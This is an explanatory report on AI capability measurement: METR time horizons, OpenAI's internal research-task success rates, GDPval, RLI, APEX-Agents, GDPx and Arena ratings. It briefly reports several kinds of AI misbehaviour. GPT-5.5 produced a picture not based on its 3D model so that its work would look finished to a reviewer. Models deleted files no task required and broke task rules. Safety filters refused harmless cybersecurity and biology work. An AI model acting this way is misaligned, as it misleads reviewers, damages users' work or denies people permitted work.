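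The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports time horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the whole logistic curve relating success rate to the logarithm of task length. They are about 3.4 doublings apart, and the slope β times that distance must equal ln 4, or 1.39, so β is about 0.4 per doubling. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, so its predicted success rate is σ(0.4 × 2.27), or about 71%. For an eight-hour task, the predicted rate is about 43%.

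The curve is therefore quite flat. Each doubling of task length cuts Opus 4.5's odds of success by only about a third, so the model sometimes completes very long tasks and sometimes fails short ones. Taken literally, the curve would put the model's 99% horizon at around seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

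A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed third.

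### Estimates from March 2025 to spring 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from a few seconds to nearly an hour. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The first four rows below come from that version, the fifth from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last from The Decoder.

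| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

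Neighbouring intervals overlap a lot, so the table is weak evidence that Opus 4.5 is better than GPT-5. But it is very strong evidence that the horizon has risen overall, since it grew more than a hundredfold between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, far more than the width of any interval.

The speed of the rise is less certain. METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days (107 to 161) with the new tasks, compared with 165 days (129 to 211) with the old ones. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, though the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for choosing them, so another reasonable selection could have given a different doubling time.

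METR also found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line. That doesn't rule out a later slowdown, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first. Lewis's doubts about scales apply here too, so a model with a ten-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as able as one with a five-hour horizon.

By the spring of 2026, the leading models were near the limit of what the test could measure. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with more than twice its horizon. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks. According to METR, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Only five tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer. If a model succeeds at most tasks, the length at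 which its success rate falls to 50% lies beyond nearly all the data, so the estimate depends on a few failures. That is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours.

In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its tasks could still identify a much stronger model, but not measure how much stronger it was.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published results from a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on these tasks. The best models of March 2025 reached about one hour. These two figures imply a doubling about every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the reported trend, but they come from different sets of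 tasks.

The new figure also allows a rare check on a forecast. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, because of Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too low. If results on the new tasks are comparable with those on the old ones, the January forecast was very good.

The update also covers work that a computer can't easily check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

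METR's main trend may overstate AI progress on other kinds of work, because its main tasks resemble those best suited to reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can immediately check whether an answer is right, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to a choice between research directions, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

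Models are also getting better at the judgement tasks. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can apparently meet this standard without being useful. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish. The score is the opinion of a few specialists, and there is no curve from which to estimate a task length.

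METR has proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon, which doesn't require a right answer. It compares how much people and an AI agent must each spend to achieve the same improvement. The agent is usually cheaper for small improvements, and people are usually cheaper for large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two cost the same.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first use of the expenditure horizon, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. From interviews and an AI model's estimates, METR calculated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models could then spend up to $10,000 per run trying to improve an already highly optimised version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement,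 while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human cost is very uncertain, and one contest can't show much about research in general. But unlike a time horizon, the measure counts the work spent on ideas that fail. That work took up most of the contestants' hours, and a timed task with a known solution involves little of it.

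### Objections to the tasks and the human times

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews differences that METR's own researchers had listed. A computer scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No task involves cooperating or competing with others. Few require the model to conserve a limited resource, and few have serious consequences for a single mistake, whereas an engineer who deletes a customer's database may not get another try.

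METR has found that these differences affect the results. In its original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

The rising time horizon shows that at least one obstacle to AI replacing large numbers of knowledge workers is disappearing, since a model that can't finish a clean eight-hour programming task is very unlikely to finish a messy one of the same length. Witkin therefore goes too far when he concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace them soon, though he is right that nobody can predict a date from the chart.

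Time horizons also depend on the type of task. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A statement such as "AI can now do day-long tasks" therefore has no definite meaning unless the speaker specifies which tasks.

The human times raise separate problems. Witkin calls the people METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its researchers' peers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) tested in late November how much errors in these times could matter. METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, even if only one or two people completed it, and leaves out failed attempts. Leaving them out makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have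 needed longest never finished. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the typical spread between individuals would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, as one would expect if the errors affect tasks of all lengths alike. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, and the line on the chart moves up without getting steeper. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, ErnestScribbler suggested that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data needed to check. If it did, its time estimates for the long tasks are too low, and the horizons of recent models have grown faster than the chart shows.

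The human times may also be much longer than the same tasks would take in ordinary work. The people METR pays have never seen the project before, and METR compares them with a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who had worked on the same software for a year might finish in a fraction of the time. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Ramez Naam, reports earlier estimates of up to a tenfold difference. If the difference is tenfold, a 27-hour horizon could correspond to less than three hours of an experienced insider's work.

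### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have started to publish how often agents succeed at tasks that their own staff give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

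By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. So the length of task that agents can complete at a given success rate is rising on these tasks too, at least at low success rates.

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Some of the variation may be because a task's length is an imperfect sign of its difficulty. Monitoring a training run, for example, can take a person hours simply because the run is slow.

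Naam argues that such data show METR's chart, and the forecasts based on it, to be badly misleading about real work. He compares 80% horizons, the length of task on which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets a horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data and about nine minutes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. He then projects what METR's test would show for current models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. The projections are roughly nine hours for OpenAI's model, 33 times the figure from its own data, and six hours for Google's, 41 times the figure from its chart.

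These projections are not METR measurements. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, so the comparison depends on an old relationship continuing to hold for stronger models. Even if it does, differences in expertise explain part of the gap. The estimated human times for OpenAI's tasks presumably reflect its researchers' knowledge of their own systems, while METR's times come from newcomers. If an insider is ten times as fast as a newcomer, only a three- to fourfold gap remains. Naam acknowledges the tenfold difference but treats the remainder as a major discrepancy.

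The choice of 80% accounts for more of the gap. Suppose that one request in ten is impossible for anyone, because it is ambiguous or a tool is broken. An agent then has to succeed on 89% of the possible requests to reach 80% overall. If β is 0.4, as it was for Opus 4.5, this cuts the measured 80% horizon by more than two thirds, but the 50% horizon by only about a third. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for such requests, but the curve is so flat that a small error in the allowance makes a large difference.

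The gap looks smaller at the 50% horizon. If we treat OpenAI's two groups of tasks as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints, fitting METR's equation to the October results gives a β of about 0.46, close to that of Opus 4.5, and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times as long. Most of that difference could be because OpenAI's staff were familiar with their own projects, but a curve fitted to two points is only a rough guide, and the two figures may describe different models.

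OpenAI's data also have weaknesses. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the September report in the same series, describes the original method. OpenAI sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need, without timing anyone doing them, and an AI system judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The November report used an updated method, according to Naam, but its human times are still estimates. If those estimates are half the true times, the real horizons are twice as long as reported.

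The researchers also chose which tasks to give to agents. They may hold back tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make the success rates higher than they would be for research work in general. They may also assign harder work as the agents improve, so that a four-hour task in October is more demanding than a four-hour task in March. The success rates would then understate how much the agents have improved. iXBT reports that OpenAI warns of such a change in the mix of tasks. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

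The results also depend on what counts as success. The November figures are for agents working alone, but people seldom use them that way on long tasks. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. METR doesn't let people help either, but its instructions are complete from the start. An OpenAI researcher may leave something out of a request and supply it later, and a test of unaided success penalises the agent for that. OpenAI said in September that, with such help, its agents could carry out some well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks done alone, but the two describe very different amounts of human labour.

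None of these problems makes it likely that agents do as well on real work as on METR's tasks. Epoch AI also tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on work from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees. METR had warned against reading an eight-hour horizon as eight hours of an experienced professional's work, so much of Naam's criticism applies to people who ignored that warning. According to Newsroom America, people still disagree about how to interpret the gap between METR's results and OpenAI's.

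For forecasting, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A constant 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so at the current doubling rate METR measures, performance on real work would lag benchmark performance by about a year and a half. Naam accepts that exponential growth would soon close even a hundredfold gap, but argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

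OpenAI's two groups of tasks give him some support. Fitting the same equation to the March results gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. By October the 50% horizon had risen to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling roughly every five months, but the 80% horizon had reached only 16 minutes. METR's horizon would have nearly quadrupled in that time at its current pace. The 80% estimates are especially uncertain because they lie far below the two-hour minimum of the data. Still, Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern on METR's own test, where its 50% horizon set a record but its 80% horizon was about the same as older models'. METR finds the 50% and 80% trends very similar over the longer run.

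The slower trend matters most for work that nobody checks. A programmer who can see at once that an agent has failed loses little by trying again and gains a lot when a half-day task succeeds, but a company that leaves agents unsupervised for half a day needs a much higher success rate. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty in both cases by timing its own researchers on a random sample of the tasks they now give to agents.

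## Tests built from paid professional work

OpenAI's success rates come from tasks that only OpenAI can see. Outside researchers who want to test AI on paid work have to buy samples of that work or pay professionals to recreate it. Since September 2025 they have built several tests this way. Unlike a professional exam, these tests require a finished product, such as a price quotation, a contract review or an animated advertisement.

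OpenAI's test, GDPval, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). APEX-Agents, from the expert-recruiting company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, set inside simulated offices (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, *APEX-Agents*, 2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis released the newest test, GDPx, on 2 November 2026. It covers 11 fields from chip design to law, according to Under30CEO, and has 206 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini 4 Carbon sfiora Claude Opus 5.5 ma costa un terzo*.

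| Test | Source of tasks | What the model receives | Time people take | How success is judged | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professionals, drawing on their own work | A full brief and the files it needs | About 7 hours on average | Experts in the same job compare the product with a professional's | 84.9% wins or ties (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| RLI | Mostly past freelance projects | A full brief and the files it needs | 28.9 hours on average, median 11.5 | Reviewers compare the product with the freelancer's | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
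| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | A request and a simulated office with about 166 files | Under 2 hours on average | An AI judge checks a list of criteria, and all must be met | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| GDPx | 14 specialist companies | A simulated workplace, sometimes with thousands of files | (The model gets up to 8 hours) | Pass or fail, averaged over three attempts | 12% (Claude Opus 5.5, November 2026) |

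When Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three of these tests for Epoch AI in February 2026, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, the best scores were 74% on GDPval, 4% on RLI and 30% on APEX-Agents. The best GDPval score has since risen to 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The best RLI score has risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, although The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave it as 16.1%. Newer APEX-Agents scores aren't directly comparable with the 30% because, as *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) explains, the leaderboard now runs models at their maximum reasoning setting, with tools that changed in July.

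### A GDPval task from brief to comparison

In one GDPval task that Brand and Burnham describe, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to send a prospective client a quote. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices. It has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and produce a finished spreadsheet.

The people who write these tasks have worked in the occupation for at least four years, and for 14 on average. They write the request, supply the files and provide the finished work that the model's output will be compared with. OpenAI's models screen each task for obvious problems, such as being too easy, and other experts then review it, five times on average. The experts also estimate how long the task takes. Multiplying that time by the median wage for the occupation gives an average value of about $400 per task.

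A model then attempts the task. Another expert in the same occupation receives the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products, and ranks the products. This takes over an hour on average. In the original study, each model attempted each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts judged each attempt. The experts could sometimes guess which product came from a model, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

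The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the original study, 47.6%. The 74% that Brand and Burnham reported was for GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, so experts preferred its work to the professional's more than twice as often as the reverse. These comparisons cover only finished products. An account manager also has to find clients, work out what they need and handle complaints about late deliveries, and the score doesn't measure how much of that a model could do.

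The score also differs from the share of products that a company could use, because work that loses the comparison may still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review tasks GPT-5 had lost, and they most often rated its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred the model's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A win can overstate the quality of the model's work, since it only shows that the model beat one professional's attempt, which may not have been very good.

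Judgements of this kind are noisy, as human experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* suggests that the experts may also reward appearance, because models did much better on slides and spreadsheets than on plain text. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 a long prompt that was mostly about checking its formatting, its win rate rose by five points. Clients care about formatting too, so rewarding it is a problem only when a neat layout hides weak content.

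### The cost of checking

A professional who uses a model's work has to check it first. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time that leaves to save. Suppose the professional lets the model try once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

On average, a professional working alone would take 404 minutes per task, and reviewing a model's output would take 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast as a person. But its win rate was 39%, so the professional would have to redo the other 61% of tasks after reviewing the output. The expected total, including the model's time and the review, is about 360 minutes per task, which makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast as before. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have been slower than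 without any model.

If the win rate were 84.9% and the other times stayed the same, the professional would be about 2.3 times as fast. Even a model whose work was always good enough would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast, because the review takes more than a quarter of the original time. Reviews would probably get quicker with practice, and this calculation leaves out the time someone would have spent checking a human's work. But as models improve, faster reviews come to save more time than a few extra points on GDPval.

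The launch tables for a later model, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, list several other tests of professional work but no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, and its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* rates models by comparing them with one another. Brand and Burnham point out that this version includes no human work, so it can show which model is better but not how often a model beats a professional.

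### How one model can score 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but only 6.3% on RLI. GPT-5.2's scores also varied widely: 71% on GDPval, 23% on APEX-Agents and 2.5% on RLI.

Missing information can't explain the difference between GDPval and RLI, because both give the model a complete brief and the necessary files. Project length doesn't explain much of it either. Models win less often on GDPval's longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate on RLI didn't fall as the time a person had needed went up. Models take minutes to produce some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. The Center therefore decided that it couldn't sensibly calculate a time horizon from RLI.

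Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing tasks that mostly produce text or office documents, while RLI projects mostly produce visual or audio work. One RLI project required a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, starting from photographs, and took the freelancer 60 hours. Language models are generally weaker at this sort of work than at text.

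RLI's selection of projects exaggerates the difference. RLI left out work that reviewers couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end development, the programming behind a website that visitors never see. Programming is among the things AI does best. A low score on RLI is therefore good evidence that models can't yet replace a 3D artist, but much weaker evidence about remote work in general.

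The limited scaffold also lowered the early scores. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had one hour per project and little of the software a designer would use. In the July results, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each product until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months therefore reflects both better models and better testing conditions. The published scores don't show how much each contributed.

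Fable 5's 15.8% is 38 of the 240 projects. The Center published three examples of Fable 5's work, none of which a client would have accepted as finished. In one, the client wanted an existing engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier models' attempts, but it had crude, rounded prongs.

GPT-5.5 did something worse on a bathroom redesign. The job required photorealistic pictures of the new room, which an architect would normally produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model but would have impressed a reviewer who looked only at the picture.

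This is one reason why RLI still uses human reviewers. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it passed about as many of the older models' products as people did, roughly 3%. It then judged two newer models:

| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, but it exaggerated their progress. According to people, GPT-5.5 gained about 3 percentage points over the older models and Opus 4.8 gained about 5. According to the AI judge, they gained about 15 and about 16. The newer models seem to have improved faster at producing work that looks finished than at finishing it.

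### Finding the right information

In many jobs, finding the right information takes much of the effort. GDPval and RLI leave this out, except for some web research, while APEX-Agents and GDPx make it part of the task.

Teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers built the offices in APEX-Agents by acting out whole projects over five to ten days. One person played the client, and the others sent emails, did research and wrote reports. The tasks use the files from these projects. In one task, a model has to decide whether the data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under European law. The folders also contain privacy laws from outside the European Union and papers about an unrelated client.

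Each task has about four criteria, and a model must meet all of them to complete it. This rule is strict, but a single wrong input does make a valuation wrong. GPT-5.2 met 38.7% of the criteria on average and completed 23% of the tasks. Given eight attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 40% of them and every time on only 11%. An AI model judges the answers, as in the Center's experiment, but it agreed with human experts on 98.5% of the criteria Vidgen and colleagues checked. A number or legal conclusion in a written answer is much easier to verify than the quality of a 3D model.

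The professionals tested leading models while writing the tasks so they could make the tasks harder. The test therefore contains too few easy tasks to represent a junior banker's assignments, and a score of 30% doesn't mean that AI could do 30% of them. The test may also contain too many tasks with a single checkable answer, since nearly nine in ten ask only for a written reply, not a file.

GDPx is harder still. In its finance tasks, a private equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find what it needs among roughly 2,000 files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that every model scored zero in law, and that only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. These results seem very odd given that leading models get nearly everything right on law and accountancy exams.

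A score of zero in a field doesn't show that a model can do none of that field's work, because the samples are small. If SemiAnalysis spread its 206 tasks evenly, each field has only about 19. A model that could do 5% of legal tasks of this kind would still score zero on a random set of 19 about 38% of the time. Tamindir says the companies that supplied the tasks also sell training data to AI developers. That gives them a commercial interest in showing developers what their models still can't do.

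The order of the leading models is even less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 12%, Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%, so first and third place are only about five tasks apart. The order was also affected by safety filters, which are programs that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests but can also block harmless work in cybersecurity and biology. TecnoAndroid reports that without those two fields and the tests of whether models follow rules, GPT-6 Astra comes first and Gemini 4 Carbon falls behind two more models. The refusals aren't evidence about a model's ability, but an employer in either field would still care about the original score, because a model that refuses the work is no more useful than one that can't do it.

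Cost matters to that employer too. Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task and Gemini 4 Carbon cost $16.29. Dividing by their success rates gives about $430 and $150 per successful task, not including the cost of paying someone to check which tasks succeeded.

### How well the tests match the economy

Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon compared common benchmarks with the tasks that make up real occupations, taking wages and employment into account. They found a "severe misalignment" between the benchmarks and the tasks, according to gentic.news' *Stanford & CMU Study*, which relies on another researcher's social media post about the work.

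GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. In each sector, it includes the occupations that pay the most in total wages among those done mainly on a computer. GPT-4o classified every task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation as digital or not, and an occupation qualified as computer work if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

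GDPval covers many occupations but only a little of the work in each. The 220 tasks used for the human comparisons include five from each occupation, and they cover 208 (14%) of the 1,470 official tasks that OpenAI checked them against. Every occupation also counts equally in the average, regardless of how many people do the job or what they earn, so a hotel concierge's work counts as much as a property broker's. Multiplying 84.9% by $3 trillion therefore doesn't give the value of the work that AI could do.

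RLI has a different weakness, which is that it includes only 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance platform that supplied most of its projects. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that its projects took about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs. Most of them are also closer to ordinary commercial work because clients had paid for them before anyone thought of using them as a test. GDPx doesn't try to represent the whole economy. SemiAnalysis left out government, property and insurance because it expects AI to earn its first large revenues elsewhere.

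### From tasks to whole jobs

Brand and Burnham expect models that improve on GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents to become more useful in practice, but mostly for help with separate tasks, not as replacements for an employee. They think that if models reached top scores on all three tests, other professions would change as programming has, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

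The first half of this conclusion is a forecast of how well the tests predict real-world usefulness. It is plausible, because someone whose job includes writing quotes would benefit from a model that writes good ones, but confirming it would require comparing models' scores with how much the models help in real offices. The second half has better support. Epoch AI's polling, reported in August 2026, found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. When Epoch tried six models on work from its own office, none met its standard for employees, although the best GDPval score had by then been above 80% for months.

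Much of a professional's job lies outside these tests. In a survey by Vidgen and colleagues, 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers spent 47% of their time on core professional activities and the rest on meetings, messages, administration, learning and unproductive time. A model that did every core task perfectly would leave more than half of the working week untouched, though it might make some of the meetings unnecessary.

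Real clients also give incomplete instructions, so the complete briefs in these tests make them easier than real work. OpenAI tested the effect of missing context by cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find certain data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra now asks specific questions when the answer could change the result, but GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents all consist of a single request followed by a single submission, so a model gets no credit for a good question. This can make the tests harder than real work, where a good employee would ask for the missing details.

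The lack of feedback mostly makes models look worse. A client who disliked the prongs on Fable 5's ring could have sent it back with a comment, as clients do with human designers, and the second version might have been acceptable. RLI counts the first version as a failure. However, a client who has to send back every drawing four times may prefer to pay a person.

The most serious omission is the severity of rare mistakes, because an average score gives a disastrous failure the same weight as a mediocre one. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval were "catastrophic", a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so just under 2% of all its work was rated catastrophic. A professional's time on the average task cost $361. If a company used GPT-5's work without checking it, and its professionals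 never made such mistakes, catastrophic errors costing an average of about $20,000 each would cancel the savings.

Some harmful actions may not affect the score. In 36 of the 30,720 attempts at APEX-Agents tasks, a model deleted files, although no task required it. At that rate, a firm that ran a thousand tasks a day would lose files about once a day on average. Other violations are common. In GDPx's tests of rule-following, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

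A test that included all of this would have to run for months in a real business. Epoch AI's favourite example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Running it involves unclear requests, impatient customers and expensive mistakes. Epoch expects more tests of this kind, but thinks they may be repeated case studies, since a single café can't provide a success rate.

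## User votes, usage and spending as evidence

Benchmark designers decide which tasks matter and what counts as a good result. Measures of utility leave both decisions to users by recording which answers they prefer, how much they use a product, and what they would pay or give up to keep it.

### Blind votes on Arena

The best-known record of users' preferences comes from Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, or clicks "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By June 2026 it had more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes, according to Arena.

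A simple win rate would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena instead estimates one rating per model from all the votes together, using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces the site's code, which uses the same constants, 10 and 400. These constants make the ratings look like chess ratings, a choice that Arena calls purely cosmetic.

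The equation can also compare models that visitors have never compared directly. Suppose A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100. Each lead corresponds to odds of about 1.78 to 1, and the odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 3.16 to 1, or 76% of the time. This works only if preferences fit on a single scale. If A is better at programming and C at writing letters, the result depends on what visitors ask.

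A 100-point lead therefore has a definite meaning, unlike a gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the lead measures how often people prefer a model's answers, not how much better those answers are. A model whose answers were always slightly clearer than its rival's could win almost every vote.

Voters also see little of each model before choosing. In the data that Chiang and colleagues published, the average conversation had 1.3 turns. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences. That conclusion is a little too strong, since Chiang and colleagues found that votes agreed well with experts' ratings. However, they studied models from 2023, which often made mistakes that any voter could spot. When two models both answer a question correctly,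 voters have to choose between them on some other basis.

### Private testing and unequal data

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published the strongest criticism of the site, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few developers were testing many unreleased versions of a model at once and publishing a score only for the version they chose. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete there.

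Picking the highest of many scores inflates the result, just as publishing only the most favourable benchmarks does, even if the scores come from identical versions of a model. For evenly matched models, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 27 identical versions would therefore be rated about 13 points too high on average, which is equivalent to roughly two extra votes in every hundred.

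The simulations by Singh and colleagues produced much larger effects, though their paper gives inconsistent numbers. In one passage, testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 adds about 50. Arena replied that the size of the effect came from an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It calculated that 50 tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new visitors vote on the released model.

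Arena is probably right about luck, but versions of a model can also really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of one of their own models, each slightly better on different benchmarks, and the versions scored 1097 and 1059. More votes would not remove a real difference. Arena considers testing several versions an advantage, because developers find out which is best. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that letting companies test dozens of models and keep the failures secret encourages them to game the system.

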